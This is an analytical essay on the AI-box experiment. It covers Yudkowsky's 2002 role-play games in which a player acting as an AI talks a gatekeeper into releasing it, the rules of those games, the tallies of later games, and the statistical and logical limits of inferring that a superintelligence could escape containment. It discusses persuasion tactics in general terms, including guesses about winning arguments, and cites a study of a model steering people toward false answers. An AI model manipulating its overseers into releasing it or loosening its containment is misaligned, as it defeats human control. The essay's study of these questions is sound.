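# From Human Persuaders to Superhuman AI: What the AI-Box Argument Proves

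## The AI-box experiment and the argument drawn from it

An AI box is an arrangement that lets an artificial intelligence affect the world only through a narrow channel, usually text that a person reads on a screen. In the AI-box experiment, a role-play first run in 2002, one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another, by text alone, to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the experiment and played the AI. His first two opponents let him out. Many readers have concluded that a superintelligence, a system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would get out even more easily than a human.

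A box is appealing because it would let its builders question a very capable AI and read its answers without giving it a network connection or machinery to act with. The entry on boxing at the discussion site LessWrong separates two questions: whether people can stop the AI from acting on the world directly, and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. The first is mostly a matter of engineering. The second concerns the gatekeeper, the person who talks with the AI and can release it, and is the main reason the entry describes a box as unlikely to hold in the long term.

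Some proposals would eliminate the conversation between the gatekeeper and the AI. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes AIs that live inside a simulated world and receive no input from outside it. People could watch the AIs, but the AIs could not see people's reactions, which a superintelligence might use to manipulate its keepers. A gatekeeper who chats with the AI gives up this protection, but he gets answers to his questions, which is why most people who imagine an AI box include a chat window.

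### The dispute of 2002

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a post of 6 July to the SL4 mailing list, presented the disagreement as a dialogue. One person proposes to seal the AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI (the list's word for a mind beyond the human level) would just convince them. The first person can't imagine anything the AI could type that would stop him from saying no. The second person then offers to test this in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he keeps refusing.

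Yudkowsky claims that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. His opponent infers that no message could persuade him to open the box, because he cannot imagine one that would. A game between two humans cannot directly test Yudkowsky's claim, since neither player is transhuman, but it can test his opponent's inference. If a human player persuades him to open the box by typing, then a persuasive message existed that he had not thought of.

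Yudkowsky aimed at the second claim. When a list member, Michael Wiik, called the whole thing ridiculous and doubted that it would prove anything, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept telling him they could imagine nothing even a transhuman AI could say to convince them, and that the point was to show them wrong. This fits the policy he gives on his page about the experiment, which is to play only against people who advocate a box for transhuman AI and say they cannot imagine how such an AI would persuade them. If one of these gatekeepers opens the box, he has contradicted his own prediction about himself.

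### The rules

In the first two games, the players agreed on little beyond secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller protocol after the second game, as a guide for later ones. He reports that he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI in both games. His only comment on its rules for the gatekeeper is that he wishes he had thought to specify them earlier.

Under the full protocol, the gatekeeper has to keep talking with the AI for the agreed minimum time. He may not turn away from the screen and listen to music until the time is up, or threaten to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI asks to be let out. Otherwise he can resist however he likes, including by making good or bad arguments, simply refusing, or dropping out of character. The minimum binds only the gatekeeper, and the AI player may continue for longer if he can hold the gatekeeper's attention. Yudkowsky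 told the list that his second game had lasted about four hours.

The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, including untold riches, but cannot offer the other person $100 in real life, arrange for somebody else to pay, or send thugs. The only real stake is what Yudkowsky calls the handicap, the sum the AI player owes if the gatekeeper refuses to release the AI. The AI player may lie freely, including about the AI's honesty in a telephone call that is supposedly outside the game.

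A release counts only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides on it. It does not count if the AI player tricks him into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. Accepting the blueprint of a nanomanufacturing device or granting a limited internet connection does not count either, even where a real AI could obviously use these to escape, so in this respect the human player has a harder job than the AI he is imitating.

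Other rules make the AI player's task easier. The AI player supplies the results of every test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one, and the players assume that it works. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what he finds. If he wants a week to think, the players note that a week has passed and continue. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, has the right to do so as well as the physical means, and may not consult friends or a committee. Real containment would differ on most of these points, with some differences helping the AI and others hindering it.

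The experiment was not meant to be an even contest. When Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, thought of trying the scenario on his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to report any such session as role-playing. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas it would have been a legitimate result of the experiment if the AI side had no chance at all.

The secrecy rule has drawn the most complaints. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained that he did not want people to read a transcript and say they would not have fallen for it. He thought they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also did not want anyone else to have "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives full control of a computer.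 Years later he gave one hint, that he had used no clever trick and had done it the hard way.

The defence makes sense if the aim is to unsettle people who are sure of themselves, but secrecy weakens the games as evidence. Nobody outside a game can check whether the gatekeeper understood the stakes in the story, whether he was tired or curious, or whether the argument that moved him would move anyone else. Outsiders do have the gatekeeper's word that he opened the box. As Yudkowsky pointed out to Wiik, the gatekeeper has the final say on whether the AI player kept to the rules, and a win does not count until the gatekeeper announces it, so the AI player cannot cheat alone. This does not rule out a gatekeeper who agreed to help. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread that a user called Byzantine Laser started for players of a science-fiction role-playing game, one poster asked why he should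 believe the games had taken place at all. Another, who wrote as Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, though they could be wrong or biased.

### The results

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out in March 2002, giving up $10, and David McFadzean let him out in July, giving up $20. Yudkowsky later played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the next two.

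McFadzean knew about Russell's release before he played. He had told Yudkowsky that it was not proof, and that he was still convinced nothing could persuade him. His own release is the more interesting of the two because the warning evidently did not protect him. The later games were a different sort of test. Yudkowsky's opponents had offered to pay him if he persuaded them, and by his account they seemed curious about the game rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it. He accepted because the sums tempted him, after checking that they could afford to lose, and stopped after losing twice. Five games are too few to give a reliable success rate, especially since the type of opponent and the money at stake changed partway through.

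### From a human player to a superintelligence

Two days after the announcement, Finney (2002) extended the argument from the games to machines in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He wrote that he would never have believed people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours of conversation. He credited this to Yudkowsky's skill and added that "a super-intelligence should be far more able to convince people."

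That half-sentence is more or less the entire argument. In the rest of the message, which is less often repeated, Finney wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would follow if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and press him with reasons for holding out, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would propose it the next time.

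Retellings for a general audience tend to leave out the doubt. *AI in a Box Experiment*, a short essay on a personal website, states the popular version plainly: "If a lowly human can convince other humans to let it out even occasionally", then the reader should imagine a being incomprehensibly more intelligent making the same attempt. The essay doesn't explain how the more intelligent being would persuade people or estimate how often it would succeed, and most readers will assume that it always would.

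The scholarly paper *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) goes further. It considers a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation that contains the code of an AI. In its scenario, people run the code on a sealed computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The paper compares this arrangement to an AI box and holds, citing earlier research, that even well-designed boxes are useless and that a sufficiently intelligent AI *will* be able to persuade or trick its keepers. Its supporting reasons are sensible. The researchers have to talk with the AI to get any benefit from running it. The AI may offer a cure for cancer in a form that nobody understands. The guards go home after work with feelings of their own, perhaps about a mind that tells them it is in pain. These reasons explain why a keeper might give in,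 but they don't establish that some keeper must, as the title's claim of impossibility requires.

Yudkowsky claimed much less. He wrote on his page that although he sometimes called the game an experiment or a simulation, its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he left readers to decide, according to their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence. He was less careful in a mailing list message of 7 July 2002, where he remarked that refinements such as a sealed laboratory around the computer would stop mattering if somebody could "clearly demonstrate" that people are unable to hold the AI. Two people had failed to keep Yudkowsky in the box, which falls short of a clear demonstration about people in general, let alone people working inside a sealed laboratory.

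Arenamontanus also drew a fairly modest conclusion. He thought the games were a good reason not to be overconfident about controlling smart systems, and he wanted somebody to run them properly and publish the results so that academics could cite them as more than an anecdote. His conclusion is the easiest to defend on the evidence of the games alone.

### What kind of argument it is

Three ideas run together in the popular version, and it helps to have them apart.

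An *a fortiori* argument takes something that holds in a harder or weaker case and concludes that it holds all the more in an easier or stronger one. If a ten-year-old can carry a suitcase upstairs, her mother can too. The inference works because the two can be compared by strength, and we know the mother is stronger. According to the box argument, if Yudkowsky could get the gatekeeper's consent to be let out, a superintelligence could too.

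An existence proof is a single instance that shows something is possible, without showing how often it happens. If one woman swims across a cold lake, we know that a person can do it, but not how many of the next hundred swimmers would succeed or whether she could do it again in colder water. The 2002 games serve as an existence proof against the man who could not imagine any words that would persuade him. A single release is enough, so Yudkowsky's two later defeats do not cancel it.

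A lower bound is a number that the true value cannot fall below. Someone who has counted thirty euros in one coat pocket knows that she has at least thirty, though she may have far more in the other. The box argument tries to set a lower bound on the chance that a gatekeeper releases a superintelligence, and the human player's record is supposed to provide it in the same way.

The existence proof is that a human player has talked a gatekeeper into opening the box, so the chance of release for such a player, *h*, is greater than zero. The a fortiori argument is that a superintelligence could do whatever the human did, at least as well, so its own chance of release, *s*, is at least as great (*s* ≥ *h*). Together they give a lower bound on *s*. How informative the bound is depends on the size of *h*, which could be one in ten thousand or one in two and still be greater than zero.

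Two questions remain open. Does a human's success in the game set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do in the same role? If so, does that bound hold outside the game, where the gatekeeper guards something real and has more to lose than $10 and his pride?

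## What one success by a human can and cannot prove

The box argument has four premises, but most people who repeat it state only one, that a human got out, and leave the listener to supply the other three.

1. A human player persuaded a gatekeeper to release him under the conditions of the game.
2. A superintelligence in the human player's place could do whatever he did, at least as well (the dominance premise).
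3. Greater persuasive skill never lowers the chance of release (the skill premise).
4. What worked in the game would also work on a real gatekeeper under real conditions (the transfer premise).

Therefore, a superintelligence could obtain release from a real gatekeeper.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept the conclusion, at least if "could" means only that there is some chance. The transfer premise depends on how people behave when the stakes are real, which is a question more for experiments than for logic. We can examine the other three premises without settling that one.

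The premise about the human player depends on the gatekeepers' word, even though it looks like the safest premise. In a discussion of a later game, which the gatekeeper lost, one commenter wrote that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or that the gatekeeper might have pretended to give in so that people would take the danger of AI seriously. Someone in the discussion sensibly suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and tell the public only whether either suspicion was true. Even without such a check, the premise is probably true, since gatekeepers in several games with different players have reported giving in.

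### What makes an a fortiori argument valid

The legal theorist d'Almeida (2017), in *Arguing a fortiori*, works out the form of these arguments from court decisions and one everyday example: a man does not touch cider, so he will certainly refuse whisky. The speaker assumes that the man refuses any drink that reaches a certain alcohol content. Cider reaches it, and whisky is stronger than cider, so he will refuse whisky too. With every premise written out, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

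The speaker doesn't need to know where the man draws the line, or exactly how strong whisky is. According to d'Almeida, such arguments are mainly useful for settling cases that nobody can measure directly. This also explains why the box argument is so attractive. Nobody can measure how persuasive a superintelligence would be or how much persuasion a gatekeeper can withstand, but many people feel sure that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

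The box argument has the same form. The scale is persuasive skill, and the threshold is the skill needed to get the gatekeeper's consent. Yudkowsky reached that threshold. Under the dominance premise, a superintelligence is at least as skilled as he was, and under the skill premise, any extra skill does not hurt its chances.

Scholars disagree about whether a fortiori arguments are valid in general. *A Refined Concept of A Fortiori Arguments for Argumentation* counts d'Almeida among those who hold that the premises guarantee the conclusion, and lists three authors who deny it. The disagreement matters less here because an argument with all its premises written out in d'Almeida's form is valid, and we can then ask whether its premises are true.

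The premise about the scale is the most likely to fail. If the man refuses cider because it is made from fruit, he may happily drink whisky. d'Almeida gives a subtler example from an insurance case about a wooden ship with drums of petrol in its hold. Much of the trial evidence suggested that any objection to carrying petrol on a steel ship applied a fortiori to a wooden one, since wood burns. An appeal judge disagreed, reasoning that a fire big enough to reach the drums would already have doomed the wooden ship, so the petrol added less to its risk than it would have added to a steel ship's. The insurer cared about the extra danger from petrol, and wooden ships rank lower on that scale even though they are more flammable.

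In the box argument, intelligence plays the role of flammability. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than Yudkowsky. But the gatekeeper's decision depends on the other party's power to get his consent in particular, through a text channel, given what he believes about whoever is typing. A superintelligence may well have more of that power too, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

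D'Almeida's analysis also shows that Yudkowsky's two defeats count little against the argument. If a man accepts beer, we can't infer whether he would accept whisky. Similarly, if a human player fails to get out, a more persuasive player might still fail or succeed. A human win therefore supports a conclusion about superintelligence, but a defeat doesn't support the opposite conclusion. Every a fortiori argument has this asymmetry, so it doesn't show that the test is rigged. Defeats do reduce the human player's success rate, and with it the lower bound that the games can set.

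Valid a fortiori arguments are also limited in what they can prove. Counsel for a rich man's widow once argued that she would have received £350,000 in a divorce and should therefore, a fortiori, receive £450,000 as a blameless widow. The judge did not accept that she must be entitled to more. As d'Almeida explains, the argument could justify giving her the same sum as a divorced wife, but the extra £100,000 needed a separate argument.

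Finney's remark in 2002 that a superintelligence should be "far more able" to convince people goes further than the a fortiori argument. A superintelligence's chance of release may be much greater than Yudkowsky's, but the argument doesn't show that it is.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who say that a superintelligence could talk its way out may mean that release is possible, that it has at least some stated probability, or that it is nearly certain, and each of these claims needs different support.

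One success is enough to show that a human player can win release. The dominance and skill premises extend this to a superintelligence playing the same game. Extending it to a real box requires only a weak form of the transfer premise, in which the chance of release may be smaller outside the game but is still above zero.

A single success can't show that the probability of release is at least *x*, say one in ten, because a player who wins only one game in a thousand will occasionally win his first. Showing this requires a success rate, estimated from a series of games against gatekeepers chosen in some known way, and even then the rate applies only to gatekeepers of that kind. The transfer premise also has to be stronger. If the chance of release falls from one in two in the game to one in a thousand in a real laboratory, release is still possible there, but its probability is well below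 one in ten.

Even a long record of human wins cannot show that a superintelligence's release is nearly certain unless the humans win nearly every time. If human players succeed one time in five, the argument shows only that a superintelligence's chance is at least one in five. To conclude that release is nearly certain, the argument needs a fifth premise, that the superintelligence's additional skill would raise its chance to nearly one with almost every gatekeeper. Supporting that premise would require evidence about what persuasion can achieve beyond the skill of the best humans, which the games did not test.

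By making many attempts on many gatekeepers, an AI could also become almost sure to persuade at least one, even if each attempt has only a small chance of success. This works only if later attempts still have a chance after earlier ones fail. If the gatekeepers all refuse for the same reason, later attempts may be no more likely to succeed than the first.

### Some gatekeeper or any gatekeeper

A commenter who tried to deduce Yudkowsky's method began by ruling out any technique that works on everyone. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win against a rock left on the "don't let Eliezer out" button. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky had a general way to make people do things, because then he would never have had to worry about finding donors for the Singularity Institute.

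The rock example is silly, but it separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that *some* gatekeeper would open the box in response to something an AI could type. The second, which is much stronger, is that *any* gatekeeper would, though perhaps with different words for each. The third and strongest is that one message would work on everybody, an idea that Yudkowsky's joke about a "root password" brings to mind. His wins support the first claim. The rock is a counterexample to the other two, so anyone defending either has to restrict it to human gatekeepers and explain why no human can behave enough like a rock.

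Under the rules of the game, a gatekeeper with enough patience and no curiosity might be very hard to persuade. The Manitoban's *The Singularity* (2014), an article in a student newspaper, explains that the gatekeeper could legitimately answer an elaborate logical argument by typing the word "beans" for two hours. By contrast, the gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game later said he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in seeing Yudkowsky's methods. He also thought Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a meaningful outside motive to hold out, such as money or status.

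In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, the forum user pinkgothic (2015) described at length a game in which the gatekeeper gave in. The first commenter replied that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI, but he accepted that someone would. This is the right response to a single success, because even if he is correct about himself, the game can still show that a laboratory should not pick its gatekeeper at random.

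But a gatekeeper who, like a rock, can't be persuaded would not suit the plan Yudkowsky was arguing against. Its supporters wanted to keep the AI in its box "until it convinces us that it's Friendly", which requires a gatekeeper who will open the box for a good enough argument. A rock would keep in a dangerous AI, but also a safe one that could cure diseases, and nobody needs to talk with an AI that will never come out whatever it types. A gatekeeper who is open to good arguments can also be fooled by bad ones that look good. He can reduce this risk by relying on tests that don't depend on the AI's word, but the rules of the game excluded such tests.

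### The argument from failed imagination

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the person who trusts the box says that he can always just say no, and that he can't imagine anything that would change that. The games provide different evidence about each of these claims.

"I can always just say no" is true, and it was true of Russell and McFadzean when they opened the box, since they could have typed a refusal. They opened it anyway, which shows that being able to refuse does not guarantee that a person will keep wanting to. A speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the same point by answering that the AI "would make you want to let it out."

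People who say they can't imagine anything that would persuade them are presumably being honest, but that doesn't mean nothing would. Yudkowsky later said he thought their brains had searched for a convincing argument and not found one yet. He never thought the game was impossible to win, because he never took other people's failed searches as proof that no such argument existed.

Failing to find a persuasive message is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how likely the searcher was to miss one. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that such a message exists, then spends an evening looking for one and finds nothing. If *m* is the probability that he would miss the message if it existed, then by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence) his new probability that it exists is *m*/(1 + *m*). If he would miss it only one time in ten, his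 probability drops from 50% to about 9%, which gives him good reason to feel safe. If he would miss it nine times in ten, his probability drops only to about 47%, so he has learned almost nothing.

McFadzean is an example of a miss. We cannot estimate *m* from one or two such cases, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. A person who asks himself what could persuade him usually looks for a sentence or a clever argument, and tests it in a calm mood with nobody answering back. This covers very little of what he would face in the game, which is a conversation of two hours or more with someone who notices what bothers him and adapts to it.

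The guesses of outsiders support the same suspicion. Some people guessed that Yudkowsky, playing the AI, must have threatened to destroy the world whenever he got out, or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. He replied that a gatekeeper would just keep saying no to either. His critics could not think of a message that would work, even after they knew that somebody had succeeded. Yudkowsky wanted them to feel this, and wrote in 2002 that "the uncertainty of unknown unknowns is what I'm trying to convey" (quoted in The Manitoban).

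The games show that a person's inability to imagine being persuaded does not prove he is safe, though he may be, because at least one person in exactly his position was persuaded. This would be true even if Yudkowsky had lost a hundred further games.

The other side can make the same mistake. Some people cannot imagine any gatekeeper holding out against a vastly superior mind, and conclude that none would. One commenter complained that people discussing superintelligence often argue that, since we can't understand it, no one can prove it wouldn't do whatever they say it would. Failing to imagine how a box could hold is also just a failed search, and it would be odd to treat it as proof while dismissing the other kind of failed search as worthless.

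### Whether a superintelligence could do whatever the human did

The argument for the dominance premise is that Yudkowsky won by typing text, and a superintelligence can type any text that he can. In the worst case, it could send the same messages. It could also answer faster, remember every word of the conversation and consider far more possible replies. Machines already persuade better than people in some settings. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, reports a study in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers.

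If a superintelligence secretly took Yudkowsky's seat in the game, the premise would be almost beyond dispute, because the gatekeeper would read the same words and believe that the same man had written them. But the gatekeeper of a real boxed AI would know that a machine was typing, and that can change the effect of the words. For example, "I've been where you are, and I regretted it" might move someone who hears it from a friend, but it would sound absurd or sinister from a computer program that has never been anywhere.

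Some readers have suggested a method that shows how serious this objection is. They guess that Yudkowsky told the gatekeeper that reporting a release would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, while reporting a refusal would leave them complacent. Other readers reply that this would break the rule against offering real-world considerations. Defenders of the method answer that the rule bans payments and favours to the gatekeeper, not arguments about consequences. No outsider knows whether Yudkowsky used this method.

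Suppose the human player won by arguing that his release would warn people about the danger of AI. The argument would work because the gatekeeper knew that "releasing" a man from an imaginary box harmed nobody. A real superintelligence could type the same words, but they would lose their force, because it would be asking its gatekeeper to risk a disaster in order to warn people about that disaster. A win by a player who could win only in this way would therefore be no evidence about the machine. The example also counts against the transfer premise, since the warning is pointless once the box is real.

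Knowing that the speaker is an AI could make a gatekeeper harder or easier to persuade. He might discount everything it typed, because he would know that it had an interest in getting out and might be much better than him at arguing. He would also have less reason to feel embarrassed about being rude to it or to worry about ending the conversation. But he might trust it more than he would trust Yudkowsky. Many people already ask AI systems for advice on important decisions, and a machine that had been right about everything for a year would have an authority that no player could establish in two hours. We cannot learn from the games which effect would be larger, because every gatekeeper knew he was talking with a human.

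Defenders of the dominance premise can reasonably reply that the machine doesn't have to repeat the human's words and can choose the words that work best for an AI. Let *p*(*w*, human) be the chance that a gatekeeper opens the box after a conversation conducted in manner *w* with someone he knows is human, and let *p*(*w*, AI) be the chance when he knows he is talking to an AI. If the human player won with manner *w₁*, his chance was *p*(*w₁*, human). The superintelligence can also use *w₁*, but its chance is then *p*(*w₁*, AI), which may be lower. If it is, the dominance premise is true only if the superintelligence can find another manner *w₂* for which *p*(*w₂*, AI) is at least as great as *p*(*w₁*, human).

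If *w₁* works 30% of the time for a human and 5% of the time for a known AI, the AI needs to find something else that works at least 30% of the time to match the human. It probably could, because it would have a far larger range of possible conversations and far greater skill in choosing among them. I think this is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence, and it is less likely to be right if the gatekeeper is suspicious enough of machines to resist everything the AI might try.

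The skill premise faces a related difficulty. A gatekeeper who knows that the AI is extraordinarily persuasive may treat any convincing argument for release as a sign of manipulation, so that better arguments make him more suspicious. This suspicion comes from the AI's reputation for skill. If that reputation stays fixed, extra skill can't hurt the AI's chances, because it can always choose to argue less brilliantly. But the builders of a superintelligence would have some idea of what they had built, so skill and reputation would probably rise together. The premise is therefore safest when the AI is more persuasive than its keepers realise.

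### What people have concluded from the games

Yudkowsky's own aim in 2002 was the most limited, and one release is enough to achieve it. A commenter who later called the experiment an existence proof was defending the same position. According to this commenter, the opposing claim was that superintelligences are easy to box because *no* level of social skill would be enough to talk one's way out. A single counterexample refutes that claim, at least if the game resembles a real box closely enough.

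The gatekeeper who lost the later game thought that wins by human players are "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could get out, given how many handicaps the human plays under. The gatekeeper had already been certain that a real superintelligence could break out, and said this certainty did not come from experiments. The gatekeeper added that winning the game would have shown little about holding out against a real superintelligence. D'Almeida's analysis supports this last remark, since a superintelligence might still succeed where a human failed.

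Others go much further. One commenter said the experiment demonstrates that an unfriendly AI is unlikely to be containable even if it can communicate only by text. "Unlikely" puts the chance of release above one half, and supporting that requires a success rate that holds outside the game. Another concluded from the existence of successful role-plays that only a real altruist with strong prior beliefs, or a spoilsport, could succeed as gatekeeper, which generalizes from a few gatekeepers to nearly all of them. The argument in the paper on messages from extraterrestrials requires near certainty, which the games cannot provide.

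Some researchers who take the danger seriously still see value in boxing. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence, lists confinement among the more promising medium-term options. This view is consistent with accepting that release is possible, since a measure that sometimes fails may still be worth having, but it would be hard to hold if release were nearly certain.

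According to a comment in the discussion of the later game, a single win is enough to make the point. One win is enough to refute the claim that no words could ever open the box. But the comment's stated aim is to get people to admit that boxing is a bad idea, and that depends on how often boxes would fail, how much damage a failure would do and what the alternatives are. One win would be enough for someone who rejects any safeguard that could fail, but that person would have to reject every other safeguard too.

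## What the role-play trials say in numbers

Yudkowsky won three of his five games as the AI, or 60%. To get a lower bound from that record, we need to know how low his true chance of release, *h*, could have been.

A standard tool for this is the Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of values of *h* that fit the results reasonably well. If *h* were at the bottom of the range, a record at least as good as the real one would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and if *h* were at the top, the same would be true of a record at least as bad. If a statistician calculated such ranges for many experiments, at least 95% of them would contain the true value, which is why the range is called a "95% interval".

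Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. If his chance of winning each game is *h*, his chance of winning both is *h*², which equals 0.025 when *h* is about 0.16. Two wins out of two don't rule out any higher value, so the 95% interval for *h* runs from about 16% to 100%. His full record of three wins in five games gives an interval of about 15% to 95%, and his one win in the three later games gives about 1% to 91%.

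These ranges are wide, but few people would trust a safeguard that failed even 15% of the time. The figure applies only to gatekeepers and conditions like those in the games. A laboratory technician on a night shift might be much easier or much harder to persuade than any of Yudkowsky's opponents.

The calculation also assumes that *h* stayed the same throughout and that Yudkowsky decided in advance to play five games. He actually stopped after losing twice, but this matters little. If he had always planned to stop at his second loss, the lower end would be about 19% instead of 15%. The change of opponents partway through matters more, because a single *h* may not describe all five games.

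*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay that finds the games suspect, says Yudkowsky can talk himself out of a box "50% of the time". His record is consistent with that rate, but also with 20% or 90%. The essay also treats the rate as a measure of his skill alone, although it depends just as much on the gatekeeper.

### Whether higher stakes protected the gatekeepers

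Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 and $20, but only the first of three played for thousands of dollars. That win refutes one commenter's conclusion, based on his record and another player's, that the AI's chances seem to be zero once a serious amount of money is at stake. Higher stakes could still have made the gatekeepers harder to persuade.

Fisher's exact test measures how strongly the five games support the idea that the stakes mattered. Suppose the money made no difference, so that the same three gatekeepers would have opened the box whatever they stood to lose. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five play for small sums, and in three of those ways both are among the three who open the box. A split at least this favourable to low stakes would therefore arise by chance 30% of the time. Even if Yudkowsky had lost all three high-stakes games, the figure would have been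 10%, so five games were too few to show whether the stakes mattered.

The test also doesn't show that money made no difference, and it probably made some. But the games with higher stakes had different opponents, curious people who had offered to pay, and the lower success rate against them might have had nothing to do with the sums.

Two later games have the same problem as evidence about money. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who had recently won a game as the AI, accepted the highest bidders as his next opponents, at $300 to play and $750 if he won. He lost both games. In the first, the gatekeeper, Alexei, had got the rules changed so that he could decide the facts of the story, which the AI player normally does. Alexei also had to leave when time ran out, and Tuxedage suspected that he would have won if they had continued. The winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,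 the new name of Yudkowsky's institute, and one commenter noticed that a regular donor could therefore lose without being any poorer than usual.

### The other games

Justin Corwin ran the longest series, playing the AI in 26 trials. According to the LessWrong entry on boxing, he approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. The entry doesn't include how many times he was released, only that he and Yudkowsky succeeded on "many - but not all - occasions". Because Yudkowsky lost at least once, that would be true even if Corwin had won every trial.

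Tuxedage later put his own record at three wins and three losses, but this seems to include a game he won as gatekeeper. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that game, against a player called Fjoelsvider, alongside his first win as the AI. Excluding the gatekeeper game, he got out in two of five games.

Three more players have reported one game each. pinkgothic won as the AI in 2015 and published the logs. In Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper describes giving in to a housemate called Ra. The AI player in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* lost to an anonymous gatekeeper, who found the game uninteresting. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists one more game with a public log but does not give its result.

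| AI player | Games | Releases | How the gatekeepers came to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 | Two doubted that an AI could persuade them; three offered money |
| Corwin | 26 | No count | Corwin approached them |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 | Mostly by making the highest offer |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 | Tuxedage took the role |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 | pinkgothic arranged a game with an acquaintance |
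| Ra | 1 | 1 | Ra challenged a housemate |
| Unnamed player | 1 | 0 | Unknown |

### Why adding them up misleads

Without Corwin's games, the table adds up to seven releases in 14 games, or 50%, with an interval of about 23% to 77%, which is narrower than the one for Yudkowsky alone. Depending on Corwin's missing count, the total with his games could be anywhere from 8 releases in 40 games to 33 in 40. The total would mean little even if he had published every result.

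The players chose one another, which could push the rate in either direction. Someone who pays $300 to be a gatekeeper may be unusually stubborn, or may care more about having an interesting evening than about winning. A housemate is easier to read than a stranger. Corwin's gatekeepers had not asked to play, which makes them the closest to ordinary people, but unfortunately his results are the ones without numbers.

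The rules also changed from series to series. Yudkowsky's rules allow the gatekeeper to do other things during the game or to answer every message with a single letter. Tuxedage's version, which pinkgothic used too, forbids both. A refusal means something different in a game that ends after two and a half hours than in one with no time limit, where the gatekeeper has to keep refusing until the AI player gives up.

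Unreported games are a worse problem, because nobody knows how many there are. Suppose AI players win one game in ten, and people report every release but only one refusal in ten. Out of 100 games, readers would hear about 10 releases and 9 refusals, and would conclude that AI players win more than half the time.

There is some evidence that gatekeepers leave wins unreported. Comments on Datawitch's account of losing as gatekeeper revealed at least two unpublished wins. One commenter had not reported a win they fully expected, and wondered whether other gatekeepers do the same. Another recalled winning easily as gatekeeper in about 2015.

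Published transcripts are skewed the other way, toward gatekeeper wins. Gatekeepers who win tend to be happier to publish the conversation, while an AI player who wins may want to keep their tactics secret for future games. One reader, who could not recall a transcript in which the gatekeeper lost, wondered whether the AI had ever really won, though pinkgothic's log does show a gatekeeper losing. Counting announcements therefore probably gives too many releases, and counting transcripts too few.

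Even an experienced player like Tuxedage can say little about how often the AI wins overall. He calls winning as the AI "ridiculously easy", but in the same post he tells gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly.

Finally, almost all the results were reported by the players themselves, though a third person has sometimes checked them. A reader confirmed that the logs of Tuxedage's first win followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game that Tuxedage lost. These checks make fabrication less likely for those games, but they provide no information about games that nobody reported.

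The players' predictions can't be used as a success rate. Alexei put his chance of losing at 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper put his below 1%, and both held out. pinkgothic's gatekeeper said 0% but let the AI out. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, before they changed the rules, and an 85% chance of winning the anonymous game. If those figures had been right, he would have had only about a 1.5% chance of losing both games. Yet the two gatekeepers who had just beaten him put his chances of beating an average person at 80% and 90%.

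### What five games can settle

The small record can still settle some disagreements, and Bayes' rule shows which. Suppose one person thinks that releases happen in 1% of games and another thinks they happen in 40%. If each game has the same chance *h* of a release, the probability of exactly three releases in five games is 10*h*³(1 − *h*)².

At 40%, this comes to about 0.23. At 1%, it comes to about 0.00001. The record is therefore about 23,500 times more probable on the second view than on the first. A person who began by thinking the 1% view a thousand times more likely than the other should now favour 40% by more than 20 to 1. (There is nothing special about 40%. A rate of 60% fits slightly better, by 1.5 to 1, so the games can hardly tell those two apart.)

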